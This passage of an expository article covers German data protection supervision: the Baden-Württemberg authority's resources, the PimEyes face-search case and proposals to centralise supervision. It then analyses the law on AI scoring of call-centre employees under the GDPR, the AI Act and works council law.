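Brink's former authority had less to spend on AI. For 2022, the state parliament gave it two posts for AI, two administrative posts for its training centre, and three temporary posts for data protection in schools. That year it also received its own chapter in the state budget, like a ministry, after years as part of the parliament's chapter. This made it formally more independent, but parliament still decides how many people it can employ. The school posts were due to end in 2024, and LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2026) reports that their loss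 has strained its advisory work.

The authority's statistics show how it spends its time:

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 2,048 | 3,757 | 3,796 |
| Reported data breaches | 68 | 2,030 | 2,747 |
| Advice given (excluding by phone) | 1,515 | 3,842 | 1,935 |
| Inspections | 16 | 111 | 33 |

In 2021 there were only ten inspections. In 2022 the authority opened 213 fine proceedings and issued 19 fines totaling €145,950. Some of the fines were for police employees who had looked up personal data for private reasons.

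Complaints take up much of the authority's time, which is a particular problem for AI supervision. A shopper can notice a camera above the till and complain about it, but a job applicant rejected by software often doesn't know that software was involved, so an authority that mainly reacts to complaints may never hear of the case. The pressure has grown since Brink left. In North Rhine-Westphalia, complaints and other submissions rose by almost 45% in 2025, to more than 18,000, according to heise's *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful actors*, an interview with Brink's successor Tobias Keber. Keber's authority also says the rising number and complexity of cases use up its entire capacity.

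Technical knowledge is harder to measure. In 2022 the authority's fines office set up its own digital forensics unit to examine seized computers without relying on outsiders. Specialists from the state criminal police, which the authority also supervises, helped it. At about the same time, two of the authority's employees were on loan to ministries, and three people from the state administration were on loan to the authority. The report praises such exchanges for spreading knowledge, and they probably do, but they also show that data protection authorities are not completely separate from the administration they supervise. In April 2023, Brink and his co-authors thought that no regulator yet properly understood ChatGPT. Article 70 requires knowledge of both technology and fundamental rights, and neither the Federal Network Agency nor the data protection authorities have enough of both.

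### PimEyes and the problem of reach

PimEyes lets anyone upload a photo of a face and find other pictures of the same person online. Netzpolitik.org investigated it in 2020, when the company was based in Poland and advertised a database of 900 million faces. Brink responded on 14 July with a press release, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung in Europa aussetzen!* (2020). He saw blatant breaches of the law, since nothing could be done with such pictures without the consent of the people in them. He also warned that people who expect to be identified at a demonstration will avoid standing out. He wanted Europe to suspend the use of such technology until society had debated it.

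This was a tougher line than he took on ChatGPT three years later, partly for legal reasons. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and PimEyes had obviously not asked hundreds of millions of people for theirs. With ChatGPT, it was an open question whether legitimate interests could justify the training. Brink's demand in 2020 was also a political appeal, whereas the Italian order was legally binding.

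When Brink did use his powers, he started by asking questions. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021), he opened proceedings against PimEyes on 26 May 2021 and gave the company four weeks to explain its legal basis, its security measures and its protection against misuse. By then PimEyes listed its address as that of a firm in the Seychelles. The authority considered the GDPR applicable because people in Europe used the service. Since PimEyes named no European base, the authority could act on its own, as Italy's data protection authority later did against OpenAI.

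CEDPO's *Data Protection Weekly 51/2022* (2022), a newsletter from a European confederation of data protection associations, reports that PimEyes sent a reply dated 1 November 2022, sixteen months after the original deadline. PimEyes stated that it only processed publicly available pictures and could not link them to identifiable people, so it wasn't processing personal data. Brink found this completely inadequate. He was right, because the service exists to find more pictures of one particular person, often on pages that also give a name or an employer. His term ended two months later. In 2023, he and his co-authors put questions to OpenAI, which had much more reason to answer than PimEyes because it wanted to do business in Europe.

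Hamburg's authority had no more success. It received a complaint about PimEyes in July 2020 and came to consider the service illegal, but closed the case after more than five years. According to *No action taken against PimEyes* by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, the authority refused to take effective action because the company now seems to be based in Dubai. Noyb sued the authority on 30 April 2026 with the support of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. PimEyes was still running at the time (kantorkel, 2026, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*).

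The authority's reluctance is understandable, since an order would take up staff time and may change nothing because nobody in Dubai will enforce it. But unlike closing the case, a formal ban might make European payment or hosting companies unwilling to work with PimEyes.

The AI Act could help here. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, which PimEyes appears to do. EU market surveillance law, which also applies to AI systems, lets the authority require internet companies to restrict access to a website if nothing else works against a serious risk. The GDPR does not expressly provide this power. Users can get around such blocks, but the blocks don't depend on cooperation from Dubai or the Seychelles. Product regulation may therefore achieve more against a company like PimEyes than the experience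 of the data protection authorities.

### One authority's decision for all

While Germany was setting up its AI supervision, politicians also wanted to reorganise data protection. In the 2025 coalition agreement, the federal governing parties promised to consolidate supervision, and a submission in the Bundestag's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister) supports partial centralisation for business. In December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed on a reform for the private sector. The reform aims to ensure that the law is interpreted uniformly and that the authorities cooperate more efficiently, according to Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Stellungnahme zur Vorlage 18/4897* (2026).

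Only 7% of companies in a survey published by Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, preferred the present system. Two thirds wanted more centralisation, but 72% wanted the authorities to recognise one another's decisions, which is possible without a central authority.

The state authorities have proposed something similar under the name "one for all". The phrase comes from German e-government, where one state develops an online service and the others adopt it. The Berlin data protection commissioner published the proposal during the 2025 coalition talks. One state authority would examine a system used in several states, and its result would bind the other authorities. Research projects and company groups with several sites would deal with a single authority. The joint conference of the authorities would get a permanent office and make uniform decisions. Brink and Härting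 discussed this approach and a reform initiative from Hamburg in episode 182.

Suppose the Hamburg authority examines a chatbot that shops all over Germany use. At present, the furniture retailer in Stuttgart can't be sure that its own state commissioner will agree with the result. Under "one for all", the retailer could rely on Hamburg's result and Stuttgart's two AI specialists could examine something else, which is the main attraction for authorities with so few experts.

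The GDPR guarantees every authority complete independence, so it isn't obvious that one can legally bind another. At EU level, authorities can object to a lead authority's draft decision, and the EDPB settles the dispute. Germany would need a similar procedure. Otherwise the most lenient authority could set the standard for the whole country, and companies would try to have their products examined there first.

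Opponents of centralisation also point to the state authorities' local knowledge. In August 2026 the Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter (2026) published ten reform proposals, warning that a central authority could displace regional and economic expertise. Even according to the submission in favour of partial centralisation, many smaller companies and regional associations value being close to their own commissioner. The Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder argue that the constitution rules out a federal supervisor for state and municipal bodies.

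Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* that the new federal commissioner, Moritz Hennemann, praised plans for data protection reform in his first public statement of priorities in October 2026. If the reform moves the supervision of companies to his office, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's first objection to making the federal commissioner responsible for AI will no longer apply. A single authority could then have supervised both a company's data processing and most of its AI, but the KI-MIG has just made the Federal Network Agency responsible for supervising that AI.

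## AI and the monitoring of employees

Brink's institute, wida, concentrates on the workplace, where people can rarely refuse a technology that collects data about them. According to its IAPP profile, which lists no funders, the institute follows the digital transformation from a civil rights perspective and develops digital projects. Brink spoke in Munich in November 2023 about the future of employee data protection. In June 2024 he published *Kontrolle am vernetzten Arbeitsplatz* (control in the connected workplace) with Maxim Keller and Ann-Marie Verhoeven. They wrote it for the Rat für Digitale Ökologie (Council for Digital Ecology), a German expert body.

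### From the supervisor to the algorithm

The paper contrasts human with automated monitoring of employees. A supervisor might occasionally walk through the warehouse or listen in on a call, and the employee usually notices. Automated checks run constantly and out of sight, and algorithms evaluate the results.

Companies could record calls long before they had AI, but somebody had to listen to them. A call centre agent who takes 60 calls a day handles about 1,200 a month, and a supervisor who listens to ten of them hears less than 1%. AI software can score all 1,200, so the agent can no longer assume that any call is unobserved. It can also compare the agent with every colleague and recheck last year's recordings when management has a new question.

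According to Basic Thinking (2024), a German technology site, the paper finds that digital control at work has increased and that AI is accelerating the trend. It analyses cases including a logistics company's warehouse, mobile work and working from home. It predicts a new "dimension" of alienation between employees and employers. Its main proposed remedy is a comprehensive employee data protection law, which Germany has discussed for decades but never passed.

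The contrast between human and automated monitoring is slightly overstated, because people can also spy in secret. In 2008 it emerged that detectives working for the supermarket chain Lidl had used hidden cameras and kept notes on employees' toilet breaks and private lives. German authorities fined Lidl companies almost €1.5 million. An employer can also announce an automated system and explain it in detail, so secrecy is a separate problem from automation, and easier to solve. Only the point about monitoring without pause is specific to machines.

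Case examples like the paper's can show how a system works and what an employer could do with it, but not how many employers do it, so the claim of a general increase needs other support. In *Digitale Überwachung und Kontrolle am Arbeitsplatz*, written three years earlier for the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs, Christl (2021) examined the growth of data collection in companies and asked whether it was leading to "algorithmic management", in which software takes over some of a manager's work.

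The evidence for the predicted harm is better. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, links increased monitoring to less autonomy, more intense work, more stress and anxiety, and mistrust between workers and management. This mistrust is close to the alienation that Brink and his co-authors describe. The agency considers teleworkers the group most affected by increased monitoring. It used its own survey of workers to study how monitoring relates to health risks. Such a survey can't fully separate cause from effect, since managers who already distrust their staff are probably more likely to buy monitoring software.

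### Scoring call-centre staff

Suppose the furniture retailer in Stuttgart has a call centre with 80 employees and a works council. Anna Weber phones about her missing wardrobe, and an agent, Lena Schmitt, takes the call. New software transcribes the recording and scores Schmitt on friendliness, speed and keeping to the script. Her team leader sees a ranking every Monday and uses it to decide bonuses.

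The GDPR protects both women. Recording a private conversation without permission is a criminal offence in Germany, so the retailer needs Weber's agreement before it records anything. Schmitt's agreement is a weaker basis because she depends on her employer and can't easily say no. The retailer would probably rely on her employment contract or on legitimate interests instead. Purpose limitation also matters if the retailer originally recorded calls only to prove what customers had ordered. The retailer also has to assess the risks in writing before it starts.

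The hardest question is whether it may score every call. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court examined software that continuously recorded how much work an insurer's claims staff were doing. It held that collecting and analysing individual steps throughout the working day seriously intruded on their personality rights, and that the insurer's interest in comparing workloads did not justify this. In 2023, however, the administrative court in Hannover let Amazon collect up-to-the-minute performance data from individual workers at its Winsen warehouse, which the data protection authority of Lower Saxony had prohibited. Amazon argued that it needed the data to move people where work was piling up and to give them objective feedback.

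These rulings are hard to reconcile, but the purpose of the data explains part of the difference. A call centre that counts waiting calls and moves agents between queues has a need similar to Amazon's. A weekly friendliness ranking doesn't help with that and is closer to the insurer's statistics. The retailer would have a much better case if it scored a small random sample and used the results for training.

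In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints. The bank had used AI to analyse recorded customer calls for signs of emotion, partly to check its employees' work. It had relied on legitimate interests without weighing them properly, and had not told callers about the voice analysis.

Schmitt also has a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. Having a team leader sign off every bonus does not necessarily satisfy this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Schmitt's team leader would therefore need the time and authority to listen to the calls and overrule the software.

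The AI Act treats systems that monitor and evaluate employees' performance or behaviour as high-risk, so the Act's strict duties apply to the software's supplier. The retailer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must inform the works council and the staff before using the system. If a decision based on the score seriously affects Schmitt, she can ask for an explanation of the software's role in it.

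These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new start date of 2 December 2027 for employment and similar uses. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives the retailer an incentive to buy early, although the GDPR applies to its software from the first day.

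Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer employees' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. If the software calculates Schmitt's friendliness from her tone of voice, it is probably illegal. If it only checks the transcript for polite phrases, the ban doesn't apply, because it covers only systems that use biometric data. According to the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may use AI to detect anger in customers' voices, but a system that processes both sides of the conversation would have to exclude the employee's voice from this analysis.

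Works council law gives Schmitt the quickest protection. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, even if monitoring isn't its purpose. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. If the retailer goes ahead without an agreement or a committee decision, the works council can ask a labour court to stop it. Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a works council needs an expert when it assesses AI, and the employer pays the expert.

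This right applies only if the employer can monitor employees, so it doesn't cover every use of AI. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a browser, and the employer couldn't see what they typed. The right applies much more clearly to the call-scoring software, which exists to show managers how individuals perform.

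### The case for using more workplace data

Employers can reply that the old system wasn't fair either. A supervisor who hears ten of Schmitt's 1,200 calls may happen to hear her ten worst, or may like her colleague better. Forum Privatheit, a German research network on privacy, argues in a white paper that more data on behaviour can make appraisals more objective, which can in turn make pay fairer. It also warns about how precise modern tracking is, citing browser histories and GPS locations.

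The argument works only if the score measures the right thing. Agents who handle complaints will have angrier calls than agents who take orders, and speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents than with others. A flawed score affects everyone, not just one team as a biased supervisor would. But a company that has the data can at least test for such errors, which is hard to do with a supervisor's impressions.

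Some researchers want to change who benefits from the data. The German project "Inverse Transparenz" worked on ways for employees to see who uses data about them and for what. idw's *Transparenz in der digitalen Arbeitswelt* presents this as a way to combine data protection with an open culture of innovation, based on trust. *Rechtliche Stellungnahme im Rahmen des Projekts Inverse Transparenz* (Heckmann, Bronner and Vogel, 2022), written for the project, examines the law on performance checks, starting from the right to informational self-determination. In Schmitt's case, a log would show her that her team leader had opened her scores eleven times in a week, and she could ask why.

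This would solve half of the problem that Brink and his co-authors describe. Monitoring would no longer be hidden, but it would still be constant, and Schmitt might feel more watched once she could see how often somebody looked. The two sides disagree about whether collecting the data is itself harmful or whether the harm comes only from misusing it. The Federal Labour Court's 2017 ruling supports Brink's side, because the court objected to the permanent pressure of being monitored. EU-OSHA's findings on stress also support it. The project's approach is more convincing for data that a company has to collect anyway, such as the change history of a software project.

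IG Metall, Germany's largest union, goes further and says employers must not use AI to monitor employees' performance and behaviour at all, which would rule out the retailer's software even with full transparency. It wants such limits set in works agreements, which are binding contracts between employer and works council. Businesses also use these agreements. Bitkom's *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026) outlines a framework agreement covering its aims, its scope and how a company introduces or changes an AI system, and discusses when such an agreement is the right approach. Ruhr-Universität Bochum has published an annotated model agreement and argues that German works council law and the AI Act both rely on informing and involving employees early.

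Works agreements have two weaknesses as a substitute for legislation. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, though large companies usually do. And an agreement can't authorise what the GDPR forbids, as the Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024. In that case, a German company testing the personnel software Workday had sent its American parent more employee data than a works agreement allowed. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded an affected employee €200.

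### The missing employee data law

Germany's main provision on employee data is section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which allows employers to process data necessary for the employment relationship and leaves the courts to decide what is necessary. In March 2023 the Court of Justice cast doubt on this provision when it ruled on an almost identical one in Hesse. It held that national rules on employee data may not merely repeat the GDPR. They must contain specific safeguards for employees, with particular attention to transparency, transfers within company groups and monitoring systems, as the data protection association GDD (2023) explained in its comments on the government's plans.

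Two weeks after the ruling, the labour and interior ministries presented plans to limit surveillance and to include self-employed people who work through online platforms (BMAS und BMI, 2023). They argued that a platform's market power and software often leave these workers with about as little freedom as employees.

The ministries' draft came in October 2024, four months after the paper by Brink and his co-authors. It distinguished short checks from lasting surveillance, set strict conditions for covert monitoring, and contained rules on profiling and AI. It would also have given works councils a say in appointing the company's data protection officer. The governing coalition collapsed a month later, before the cabinet had approved the draft. Brink is not known to have commented on the draft itself.

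No new draft law on employee data is known to be under way in 2026, and the present coalition has other priorities. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* that in July the coalition planned general exemptions from data protection rules for small and medium-sized companies, which make up 99% of German companies according to the headline. Germany can't exempt anyone from the GDPR by itself, so the biggest changes would need a majority in Brussels. The furniture retailer might qualify if it is small enough, but it would still need the works council's agreement, because that duty comes from labour law.

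The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let companies refuse people's requests for their personal data if they abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Employees often make such requests when fighting a dismissal, and Uber drivers have used them to find out how the company's software made decisions about them. Turki (2026) reports in *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes the package would weaken employees' data protection rights. The Commission did not carry out a comprehensive impact assessment beforehand. If Schmitt suspected that the software marked her down for her accent, she would need her scores and the recordings to prove it, and the retailer could argue that she only wanted them for a lawsuit.
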